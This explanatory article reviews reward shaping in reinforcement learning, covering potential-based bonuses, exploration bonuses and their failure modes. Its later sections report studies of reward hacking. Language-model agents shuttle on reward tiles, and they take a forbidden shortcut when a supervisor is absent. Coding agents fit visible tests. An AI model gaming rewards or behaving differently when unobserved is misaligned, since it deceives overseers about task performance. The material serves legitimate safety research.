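Another approach is to cancel out the bonuses within each episode. In Generalized Reward Matching, a method that Bahrpeyma reviews, the designer can start from a bonus of almost any form in an episodic task. The method subtracts each bonus in full by the end of the episode, but never before the agent receives it. The amount subtracted grows with the delay to offset discounting. For example, a soccer agent that received 0.1 for touching the ball might lose 0.105 five steps later. The bonuses would then add nothing to its return over the episode, however often it touched the ball.

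### Episodes that end

The proof dropped the term γ<sup>N</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>N</sub>) because it shrinks to zero on an endless path. Most training uses episodes that end, so the term remains, and its value depends on where the agent finishes.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how the potentials assigned to the ends of episodes can make the wrong action look best. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to an ending with reward 0 and potential 1,000. The other leads to an ending with reward 100 and potential 10. At a discount factor of 0.99, the shaped reward is 990 for the first ending and about 110 for the second. The agent picks the first ending, which is the wrong one, at any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.10.

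The mistake can be much less conspicuous. Suppose an engineer subtracts 1.5 from every potential in the corridor, including the goal's. This looks harmless, since the agent receives only changes in potential. The start is now at −3.5 and the goal at −1.5. Shuttling earns 3.50, but the walk to the goal earns only

$$0.99^{19} - 1.5\times 0.99^{20} + 3.5 \approx 3.10$$

and the robot does better to stay away.

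Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. The last bonus then becomes −Φ(*s*<sub>N−1</sub>), which cancels the potential the agent had built up. With this rule the walk earns 4.33 in the shifted corridor and shuttling still earns 3.50, so the gap is 0.83 again. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no bonus on the last step, but this fails because differences in potential between the states just before the end can change which behaviour is best in the same way.

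The rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. The state the agent is in when the episode stops counts as terminal, even though it keeps its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it. If training stops every corridor episode after 10 steps, the robot can never reach the goal, so its true return is always 0. With the original potentials and without the rule, walking forward earns 1.10 and shuttling earns 0.19, whereas both earn 2.00 with the rule.

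In that example the agent learns something useful only if the designer breaks the rule, and some researchers do so deliberately. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) lets terminal states keep their own potentials for a stronger effect on learning speed, at the risk of changing the best policy. That may be reasonable when the designer can check the final policy against the task reward, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

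### Shaping as a first guess

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the estimated return from taking that action there and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually picks the action with the highest one. Klassen's slides prove the theorem by showing that potential-based shaping lowers the correct Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount:

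$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

At the start of the corridor, stepping forward is worth 0.826. Stepping back is worth 0.810, which is less because the detour delays the goal by two steps. With the original potential of −2.0, these values become 2.826 and 2.810, so stepping forward is still better by 0.016. The identity also holds for the Q-values of any fixed policy, so a policy that was nearly the best remains nearly the best.

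Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, goes a step further and shows that a designer can get the same effect with no bonus at all. Take two learners. The first starts with a table of zeros and receives the bonuses. The second receives no bonuses, but each Q-value in its table starts out equal to the potential of the state. Both use Q-learning, a standard algorithm that corrects the value of the latest action by a fraction of this error:

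$$\text{error} = \text{reward} + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Suppose both robots take one step forward from the start of the corridor. The first gets a bonus of 0.119, and the other two terms in its error are zero, so its error is 0.119. The second gets no reward, but its table has −1.9 for the new state and −2.0 for the old one, so its error is 0.99 × (−1.9) + 2.0, which is also 0.119.

Both learners make the same correction, so their tables still differ by exactly the potential. The same holds after every later step, as long as the learners have the same experiences. They also choose actions in the same way under most common selection rules, because those rules depend only on the differences between the values of actions in a state. The potential adds the same number to the value of every action in that state, which leaves the differences unchanged.

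Potential-based shaping therefore amounts to an initial guess about how good each state is, which the agent's experience then corrects. Ideally, the designer already knows the return the best policy would get from each state and uses it as the potential. The best action in the corridor then earns a shaped reward of 0 and a step back earns a negative reward, so the robot has to look only one step ahead.

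Designers rarely know these values, but they can often estimate them. Klassen describes a grid world from Ng and colleagues in which every step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time. Reaching the goal from a square eight moves away should take about ten steps, so that square gets a potential of −10. In another version, the agent must collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Ng and colleagues estimated the total number of steps, divided it into five equal legs, and counted how many legs were left, treating the agent as always halfway through the current one.

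Wiewiora's proof applies to learners that store their values in a table. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the same equivalence for neural networks, or for policies that depend on the absolute size of the Q-values. If the potential depends on the action as well as the state, shaping lowers the Q-values of different actions by different amounts, which can change their order. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, explain that the agent must add the potentials back to its Q-values before comparing actions.

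### What the guarantee covers

Under the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves how policies rank by return under the task reward, including any mistakes in that ranking. If the warehouse robot's task reward gives 5 points a step for standing by a faulty scanner, standing there ranks as high with shaping as without it. Potential-based shaping also doesn't make a lenient collision penalty stricter or prevent crashes while the agent is learning.

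The original result also assumes that the potential stays fixed throughout training. Later work extends it to potentials that change, under conditions that are easy to get wrong. Behboudian and colleagues found that one published method for learning a potential during training could still change which policy is best.

Even if a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, the agent may never find that policy. Bahrpeyma distinguishes whether a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original from whether the shaped problem is easier to solve. Ng and colleagues answered the first question for potential-based bonuses. Only partial results exist on the second, for particular methods, and by Wiewiora's equivalence a badly chosen potential can slow learning as much as a bad set of starting values.

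## Why can shaping harm learning even when the best behaviour stays the same?

Two rewards with the same best policy can lead to very different learning. The theorem on potential-based shaping compares the total returns of finished policies, but a learning algorithm has only the rewards from the steps its agent has taken so far, and it may change the policy after every step or every few hundred steps. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can even steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment.

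### Learning from one step at a time

In the corridor example, where the potential is −0.1 times the distance to the goal, a step forward from the start earns 0.119 and a step back loses 0.079. Subtracting 12 from the potential of every square except the goal, which stays at zero, adds 0.12 to the reward for each ordinary step and 12 to the reward for the step into the goal. Every policy's return rises by exactly 12, so the ranking of policies is the same, but a step back from the start now earns 0.041.

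Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with a table of zeros and tries the step back first. That action's value rises above zero while the untried actions stay at zero, so the agent prefers to step back whenever it returns to that square. Exploration will eventually correct the mistake, but perhaps not before training ends.

Even an ideal potential can fail in this way. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true value of each state as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, so that only the best action avoided a penalty. An agent whose value table started at zero learned quickly, but agents whose tables started at −1 or +1 hadn't converged after 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at +1 has to try every action, perhaps several times, before its values become realistic. For an agent that starts at −1, even a poor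 action can look better than the untried ones after one try.

Müller and Kudenko address this problem by adding to the potential a constant chosen to match the agent's starting values and the usual reward per step. In a grid with a reward only at the goal, the agent needed a matching constant to find the best route within 250,000 steps. This is harder with neural networks because their starting values are random and can change even for states the agent has never visited.

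Small steps cause another problem. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a current potential of 0.5, a step has to raise the potential by more than about 0.005 to earn a positive shaping reward. A slow robot that raises it by 0.004 per step makes steady progress but gets a small penalty each time. No constant removes this problem entirely if the potential can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

Many of the experiments below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from each situation. PPO makes an action more likely if the rewards that follow are better than the critic predicted. With common settings, it gives later prediction errors about 6% less weight per step, so their weight halves about every 11 steps, and beyond that PPO relies mostly on the critic. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026),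 in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that potential-based shaping would cancel out of these comparisons if the critic's predictions already accounted for the potential. An untrained critic's predictions don't, so shaping can push the policy in the wrong direction early on.

### A wall in the way

A robot stands against a wall. The goal is on the other side, two squares away in a straight line, and the only opening is three squares to the right. The shortest route takes eight steps: three to the right, two through the opening and three back to the left. Each of the first three steps takes the robot further from the goal, and it is no closer than when it started until the seventh.

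Suppose the potential is −0.1 times the straight-line distance. Pushing against the wall earns 0.002 per step, because of the discount factor, while the first step to the right loses 0.021. After three steps, the robot has lost 0.150 if it walked towards the opening and gained 0.006 if it pushed against the wall. Over a whole episode the shaping adds 0.20 either way, so the route through the opening is better by the full value of the goal. But a robot that has never reached the goal has never received that reward, and every small change to its behaviour appears to reduce its reward. It is at a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves even though a very different behaviour would be better.

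*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration of this problem. Agents received a single reward at the end of each episode, either 1 for reaching the goal or minus the remaining distance if they fell short. This reward isn't potential-based, but reaching the goal is still the best result because every other ending scores below zero.

In a two-dimensional maze, agents trained with PPO on this reward consistently went to a corridor at the top and never reached the goal. The same happened in a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot, where one network chose intermediate targets and another moved the legs. Methods that used only the reward for success did a little better. In the first maze, an agent with a bonus for surprising experiences found the goal in one of five runs, as did an agent trained with hindsight experience replay, which treats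 the place where a failed attempt ended as if it had been the goal.

A distance reward can create a local optimum even when no wall blocks the agent's way. In another task, the agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid of pixels and switched them on or off to reproduce a picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels, and the agent never had to increase it to succeed. But if 20 of the picture's 169 pixels are on, switching on a random pixel is a mistake about 88% of the time. An agent that still moves almost at random learns that switching pixels lowers its reward, and it stops before it has learned which ones to switch. Trott and colleagues' agents made no progress on this task. In a building task in the video game *Minecraft*, the distance reward similarly taught an agent within about 1,000 episodes to stop placing blocks.

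### Paired attempts

Trott and colleagues' remedy, called Sibling Rivalry, uses the agent's own behaviour to locate the trap. The agent makes two attempts with the same policy, starting point and goal. Each attempt then gets a new reward that depends on where the other one ended. An attempt that reaches the goal gets 1. Any other attempt gets

$$r' = \min\,[\,0,\ -d(s,g) + d(s,\bar g)\,]$$

Here *d* is distance, *s* is where this attempt ended, *g* is the goal and ḡ is where the other attempt ended. An attempt scores higher if it ends near the goal and far from where the other attempt ended, but it scores above zero only if it succeeds.

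If both attempts end where the robot started, against the wall, each gets −2. If instead the second ends beside the opening, it is 3.6 squares from the goal and 3 squares from where the first ended, so it gets −3.6 + 3 = −0.6. Under the plain distance reward, ending at the opening would score 1.6 points worse than ending at the wall. Now it scores 1.4 points better than each attempt does when both end at the wall.

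The attempt that ended closer to the goal is the one at the wall. Its new reward is 0, which is even higher, so learning from it would strengthen the behaviour that the method is meant to stop. The algorithm therefore leaves this attempt out of the update. In general, it learns from the closer attempt only if that attempt reached the goal or ended within a set distance ε of its sibling, and it always learns from the attempt that ended further away.

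The extra reward disappears as the agent improves. If one attempt reaches the goal, ḡ and *g* are the same place, so the two distances cancel and a failed sibling gets a reward of 0. The agent then receives only the original reward: 1 for success and 0 for failure.

With this change, PPO found the goal in every run in both mazes and learned the pixel task. The *Minecraft* agent learned to build accurately. However, the method needs complete episodes and some control over where they start. It is also less reliable when distance is a very poor measure of progress. In the longest U-shaped maze, nearly every point along the correct route scored worse than the dead end, and the agent succeeded only with a carefully chosen ε.

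### Comparing potentials under the same conditions

Trott and colleagues' reward wasn't potential-based, so their results don't show whether the problem came from straight-line distance or from the form of the reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar separated the two in a pre-registered study, recording the main conditions, measures and statistical tests before running it. They did 160 training runs, ten for each condition, and the conditions differed only in the task, the agent's view and the reward.

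Both tasks use a 9-by-9 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In one, a wall with a single opening crosses the grid. In the other, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The map changes in every episode. The agent sees only the 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 block of squares in front of it and has no memory. If it reaches the goal within 324 steps, it gets a reward between 0.1 and 1, which is higher the sooner it arrives.

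One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path around walls and lava. Both equalled −1 at the start and 0 wherever an episode ended at the goal or in lava. Each run lasted 3 million steps. The main measure was the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the success rate averaged over training.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
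|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7-by-7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5-by-5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7-by-7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5-by-5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line one with both views. It also beat no shaping, although with the wider view the corrected p-value was 0.0499, barely under the usual 0.05 threshold. The straight-line potential was no better than no shaping, and with the wider view the agent never learned in three of the ten runs.

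The unshaped agents rarely died late in training. By the end, those with the wider view died in about 2% of episodes and ran out of time in 22%, and in 88% of those timeouts they never crossed the lava line. They had learned to avoid lava but often couldn't find the opening. A potential that follows the shortest path leads the agent directly to the opening. With this potential, the agent ran out of time without crossing in 6% of episodes, compared with 23% for the straight-line potential.

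Unshaped agents already did well in the wall task, so shaping had little room to help, but it could still do harm. With the narrower view, the straight-line potential lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.82, a statistically clear difference. This happened even though the theorem guarantees the same ranking of policies, apart from a small discrepancy caused by the time limit. The average score was lower still with the shortest-path potential, but results varied so much between runs that the difference wasn't statistically clear.

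For comparison, the researchers also tried the kind of bonus that can change the best behaviour by rewarding loops. It rewarded any reduction in straight-line distance and deducted nothing for moving away. The agents learned neither task in any of the 20 runs, and they went round in loops in nearly every test episode.

### Early deaths in the lava

During the first 500,000 steps, agents with the wider view died in 22.5% of training episodes without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the narrower view, they died in 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2% of episodes, respectively.

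Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted more deaths because, under Grześ's rule, the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, including in the lava. Halfway to the goal in a straight line, the potential is −0.5, so stepping into lava there raises it to 0 and immediately earns the agent 0.5. The best ordinary step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

Over a whole episode, an agent that reaches the goal collects the same discounted total from shaping as one that dies in the lava, plus the task reward. But it collects the shaping reward over many steps, whereas the agent that enters the lava gets the rest immediately. Until an agent has learned to reach the goal, it has little experience to weigh against that immediate reward. The straight-line potential probably caused more deaths because it often rewards moving directly towards the lava, while the shortest-path potential rewards going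 around it.

The researchers tried to fix this by lowering the straight-line potential of squares next to lava, but it made no clear difference to learning. Agents still died in 56.3% of early episodes. The lower potential discourages the agent from approaching lava, but an agent already beside it gains even more by stepping in, because its potential rises to zero from a lower value. The squares around the opening also get a lower potential, which discourages the agent from using the only safe route.

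Müller and Kudenko saw a related effect in a grid where the agent lost 1 point per step. The constant that helped the agent learn also gave it a large reward when an episode hit the time limit. In some runs, the agent got stuck returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time.

### Loops with no known cause

The low average for the shortest-path potential in the wall task combines two very different outcomes. With the narrower view, seven of the ten runs ended with success rates of 94% to 100%. The other three never learned, and their agents moved in loops until time ran out in almost every training episode.

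An explanation seemed to be at hand. For any ordinary step, the bonus splits into two parts:

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) = [\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)] + (\gamma-1)\Phi(s')$$

The first part rewards progress. The second is positive whenever the potential is negative, even if the agent stands still. At the starting distance, it adds 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over 324 steps before discounting. In the failed runs, the agent collected more undiscounted reward in episodes that ran out of time (2.51 to 2.77) than in episodes where it reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

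Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except the goal, so that standing still brought a small penalty instead. Two of the ten runs still never learned, whereas all ten unshaped runs had, and on average the agents looped about as often as before. They suggest that the critic may predict shaped returns poorly from such a narrow view, or that the software's automatic rescaling of rewards may play a part, but they tested neither idea. They also chose this follow-up after seeing the first results, and ten runs are too few to settle much.

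The study used two small tasks, one algorithm and one group of settings, which the researchers did not tune separately for each reward, so its figures may not carry over to other learners. It does show that potential-based bonuses can produce very different training results and that the failures have more than one cause.

### Robots and video games

Results on larger tasks are more mixed. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, adding three shaping terms for upright posture, body height and leg position. The direct version rewarded the robot at every step for being close to the target posture, while the potential-based version rewarded it for getting closer.

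The potential-based version learned only slightly faster, but it was much easier to tune. Its results changed far less when the researchers varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its normal value. With large weights in the direct version, the robot held the target posture instead of running well. An upright posture was an especially poor target because running naturally involves leaning into turns.

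They gave up the theorem's exact guarantee by calculating the bonus with a discount factor of 1, because training was unstable otherwise. This change removes the second term in the equation above, so standing still earns no bonus.

In long video games, preserving the guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same can make a bonus useless. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations in *Montezuma's Revenge*, then cancelled it within each episode, as in Generalized Reward Matching. The required deduction grows quickly with the delay. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a deduction of about 23,000 a thousand steps later. Agents that received the whole deduction on the last step never scored a point. Deducting each bonus after one step worked better, but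 still did worse than leaving the bonus uncorrected.

The potential can also be learned rather than designed by hand. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's own current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a number η, so the potential improves as the estimates do. Across 40 Atari games, the method raised the overall score from 45% to 60% of human level. It improved results by more than 10% in 21 games and made them worse in six. These counts favour the method because the researchers kept the best of six values of η for each game.

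Adamczyk and colleagues' proof that the method converges covers positive values of η only up to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), or about 0.005 at the discount factor they used. The best value overall was about 2, some 400 times larger, so the proof doesn't explain the results. It is also unclear whether the gain comes from better guidance, since the potential contains only what the agent has already estimated. For one simple learning rule, they show that the method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number, which triples the learning rate at η = 2. The Atari agents used a more complicated rule, but faster updates may account for part of the improvement.

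Other automatically generated potentials have done worse. In *RECREG* (2026), a paper on learning under safety rules, one such potential made training less stable in a small grid world and left the agent with a suboptimal policy. With a second learning algorithm, the agent ended up with the safest available policy, which earned no reward.

### When does shaping help?

Bahrpeyma describes a theory that shaping works by shortening the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and a reward that gives useful information about that action. In the lava task, an unshaped agent may need 20 good decisions before it learns anything from the goal. The shortest-path potential gives it useful information after every move. Frequent rewards help only if they guide the agent along a route it can take. The straight-line potential also gives a reward after every move, but near an obstacle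 that reward often favours moves in the wrong direction.

Shaping also helps only when the agent struggles without it. The shortest-path potential made a large difference in the lava task, where unshaped agents often failed to find the opening, but gave no benefit in the wall task, where they usually found it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also cite an experiment with fast-flying drones in which the success rate at the highest speed was zero when the reward used straight-line distance and about 44% when it used shortest-path distance. That reward wasn't potential-based, so the result supports using shortest-path distance more than it supports using the potential-based formula.

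The benefit of shaping is still hard to predict. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) measures a task's difficulty by roughly how many steps ahead an agent must compare its options carefully if it judges everything after that by acting at random. On 77 shaped versions of small grid tasks, the measure's predictions of how much shaping would change training time had a correlation with the actual change of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. These predictions offer some guidance, but they are not accurate enough to replace a trial run.

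A good potential can also require knowledge that the designer doesn't have. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated the shortest path from a complete map that the agent never saw, but a designer with such a map could often plan the route directly. Straight-line distance is the easy choice for a designer without a map, who may not know about the wall until the robot gets stuck behind it.

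## Does more exploration or a more capable agent close the gap?

A robot stuck behind a wall would benefit from exploring more, because its reward for reaching the goal is correct and it only has to find the way round. The warehouse robot would not, because more exploration would take it to the faulty scanner sooner. An agent that searches more widely or reasons better might therefore find the behaviour the designer intended, or it might find more ways to earn reward for something else. The outcome depends largely on whether the intended behaviour also earns the most reward.

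### Language models on a small grid

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small test environments from 2017, for language models. The model receives the grid as text, writes out its reasoning, and moves up, down, left or right for at most 50 steps. Each environment has an observed reward, which training can use, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. The two rewards differ in five of the nine environments.

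In Boat Race, the designer wants the agent to complete laps of a small circuit. The agent earns observed reward for stepping onto arrow tiles in the direction of the arrow, so it can also collect reward by repeatedly stepping onto one arrow and back off. In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a tile that the agent should avoid. The observed reward penalizes crossing this tile only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward penalizes it either way.

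The researchers first tested four models that had not been trained on the grids. The prompt gave the agent's symbol and the four moves, but not the goal or the reward. In one Boat Race episode, GPT-5-mini began alternating between two tiles after step 36 and continued even though it described the oscillation in its written reasoning. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before each move, completed laps and averaged a hidden reward of 48 out of about 50.

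These first tests are weak evidence of reward hacking, because a model that knows neither the goal nor the reward may just fail to guess the task. In Boat Race, all four models even had a higher hidden reward than observed reward. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, still less than half the maximum. A model can also score well by misunderstanding the task. In a test of whether an agent tries to avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well because it mistook the off switch for an item to collect.

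Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. They used GRPO, a group-comparison method like the one Huang and colleagues used, with four attempts per group. In Boat Race, models of every size learned to shuttle on and off a single arrow tile.

| Model in Boat Race | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | −24 | −23 |
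| Qwen2.5-7B after training | about 22 | near 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | −35 | −29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after training (run cut short) | about 22 | near 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, untrained on the task | 24 | 48 |

In Absent Supervisor, the two smallest models ended with a hidden reward near zero and a much higher observed reward. Two of the three 7B runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10, while the third stalled. The 14B model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden. The researchers stopped the 14B runs in these two environments for budget reasons, after more than 100 training steps but before they fully converged, so longer training might have changed the result.

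Training opened a gap between the two rewards, but the hidden reward also rose. For the 14B model, it rose from −29 to about 0 in Boat Race and from about −63 to 25 in Absent Supervisor. Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter test of reward hacking requires the true reward to fall below that of a base policy. If the untrained model is the base policy, these runs don't meet that test. The models became more competent but still fell well short of the intended behaviour.

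### Is lock-in the whole explanation?

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the results to lock-in. A language model can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it finds a rewarded behaviour almost at once. GRPO reinforces that behaviour because it scores higher than the more variable attempts in the same group, and the model never samples the better behaviour. An agent that started by moving at random would do worse at first but would try more behaviours.

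They tested several remedies:

- **Finer credit assignment.** An algorithm called GiGPO also compares individual actions taken from the same state. It produced the same behaviour as GRPO in both environments where they tried it.
- **Exploration prompts.** A prompt told the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move. The model explored more at first, then found the shortcut in Absent Supervisor and settled on it.
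- **A longer history.** Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two didn't help it to break out of the pattern.
- **An entropy bonus.** This rewards the model for being less predictable. A small bonus didn't stop the exploits, and one ten times larger made the model write incoherent text.

The entropy result is not very surprising, because the bonus encourages variety in each token (a word or piece of a word), while finding a new route requires sticking to an unusual plan for many steps.

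However, lock-in seems to be only part of the explanation. The trained models earned about 22 points of observed reward by shuttling, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24 by doing laps, so a model that discovered laps would have gained very little by switching. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more than the safe route whenever the supervisor is away, so a model that had tried both would still have reason to take the shortcut. Exploration can't change the observed reward, which gives a model little or no reason to prefer the intended behaviour in either environment.

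Lock-in is a much better explanation for Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden rewards are the same. The agent loses 1 point per step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or falls into the water. The smaller models mistook water for the goal, as did the 7B model. Drowning quickly loses fewer points than wandering for 50 steps, so GRPO reinforced it. One 14B run found the real goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum, but this was not consistent across runs. The models missed the intended behaviour even though it earned far more reward than what they learned.

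### Why a near-tie is unstable

Another problem is that laps and shuttling earn similar rewards. Suppose a boat in a race loses 1 point per step and gains 3 for entering an arrow tile in the right direction, and every second tile has an arrow. Over 50 steps, the boat gains the 3 points 25 times with either behaviour, for a total of 75 − 50 = 25 points.

If the designer adds a tiny reward for each step in the right direction, an agent doing laps earns it 50 times and a shuttling agent earns it 25 times.

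| Extra reward per step in the right direction | Laps | Shuttling | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 25.50 | 25.25 | Laps |
| −0.01 | 24.50 | 24.75 | Shuttling |

The best possible score falls only from 25.50 to 24.75, but the number of laps under the best policy falls from several to none.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that this is a general feature of reinforcement learning. Let Q* be an action's Q-value. If the reward changes from R<sub>1</sub> to R<sub>2</sub>, then

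$$\max|Q^*_{R_1}-Q^*_{R_2}| \le \frac{\max|R_1-R_2|}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, changing the reward by at most 0.01 per step changes the value of any action by at most 1 point, but there is no such limit on how much the best policy can change. If two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make either one the only best choice. If one action leads by 4 points, a change of at most 0.01 per step can reduce that lead by at most 2 points, so the best choice stays the same. The abrupt switches in the corridor and in Marklund and colleagues' three-state problem also happened where two behaviours were nearly tied.

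Xu argues that near-ties are common for language models because a question can have many acceptable answers. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that reasons properly may score the same as one that guesses and then invents a justification. A small extra reward term, such as a penalty for needless length, can then favour better behaviour. But the theorem is about the best policy, not the policy that training finds. In the boat race, a model that already shuttles might keep shuttling after the designer makes laps slightly better.

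Xu also proves that rewarding entropy makes the policy change smoothly, but also makes its behaviour more random. In a simple version, the agent chooses between the two plans with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their scores. It does laps 56% of the time when the extra reward is +0.01 and 44% of the time when it is −0.01. This removes the sudden switch, but the agent now shuttles in about half of its races whichever plan is better.

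### More capable agents

Experimental evidence that a more capable agent could widen the gap predates the focus on language models. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each proxy, they trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks led to lower true reward for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

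In a case similar to the blocked on-ramps in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, the reward was again average speed, used as a proxy for short commutes. Small policy networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised average speed but made commutes much longer. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the smaller networks.

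Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In a traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. In *Riverraid*, longer training at first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. Late in training, the two rewards were usually still positively correlated, but less strongly than at the start, as expected when a policy moves towards situations where they disagree.

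How bad these outcomes are depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the COVID task, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it also included a political penalty for restrictions imposed before the public could see a crisis. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. This lowered the true reward, which counted only money, although many patients would prefer the trade-off.

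Greater capability did not cause this harm under the other four proxies. One of them rewarded a *Riverraid* agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks usually flew better and survived longer, and therefore got a higher game score, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start.

Recent results for language models are also mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between a coding agent's scores on visible and hidden tests. Models with better general knowledge had smaller gaps, although even the strongest had one. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. A model that can write the program properly has less to gain from code that only fits the tests.

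By contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found reward hacking only above a certain model size in one coding environment, and only in models that could also predict what the flawed evaluator would accept. Training may matter as well as size. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review that cites these figures, calls them suggestive but does not infer a general effect of scale, because models of different sizes also differ in training, prompts and tasks.

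*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the worst exploit available to a type of model from the exploit that training finds. The exploit found also depends on the search method and the training budget. A larger model can carry out more exploits, but also more of the behaviour the designer wanted.

### Rewarding exploration itself

A designer can encourage exploration by adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. One common method, random network distillation (RND), trains a network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The predictions are less accurate in unfamiliar situations, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus. The bonus shrinks as situations become familiar, ideally leaving only the task reward.

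In the "noisy TV" problem, an agent finds a source of endless random images and keeps watching because the images never become familiar, so each one earns a bonus. Agents trained with RND on *Montezuma's Revenge* similarly seek out danger, a behavior called "dancing with skulls". The bonus acts as a second reward, and an agent can earn more of it by neglecting the task.

As one remedy, Behboudian and colleagues proposed reducing the bonus to zero during training. Forbes and colleagues tested this in *Montezuma's Revenge*, with the bonus reaching zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the bonus ran out and never recovered. Cancelling the bonus within each episode had also worked badly in this game.

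Their method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes the bonus only when the bonus would reverse a choice. It estimates future task reward and future bonus separately, both for the current policy and for each action the agent takes. If an action is worse than the current policy at the task but looks better once the bonus is included, ADOPS cuts the bonus until the action looks slightly worse. If an action is at least as good at the task but looks worse with the bonus, ADOPS raises the bonus until the action looks equally good.

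Suppose that from a room the current policy is expected to earn 10 points of task reward and 2 of bonus, for a total of 12. Going to watch a noisy television would bring 9 and 5, for a total of 14, so the method cuts the television's bonus by slightly more than 2 to bring the total just below 12. Opening a door would bring 11 and 0.5, for a total of 11.5, so the method adds 0.5 to make 12. An action expected to bring 9 and 2.5 needs no correction, because its total of 11.5 is already below 12.

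The agent can therefore keep receiving bonuses throughout training, and some actions can earn a larger total bonus than others. Potential-based shaping doesn't allow this. The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policy assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that changing one action in one state would clearly improve.

Neither assumption holds early in training, when the estimates are poor, so Forbes and colleagues tried a version that phases the correction in gradually. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it scored higher than the uncorrected RND bonus (p = 0.038, 20 runs each). All three versions of the method beat the fading bonus and the cancelled bonuses. These results come from a single game. The size of the bonus also matters, since one version learned faster when the researchers halved the original bonus.

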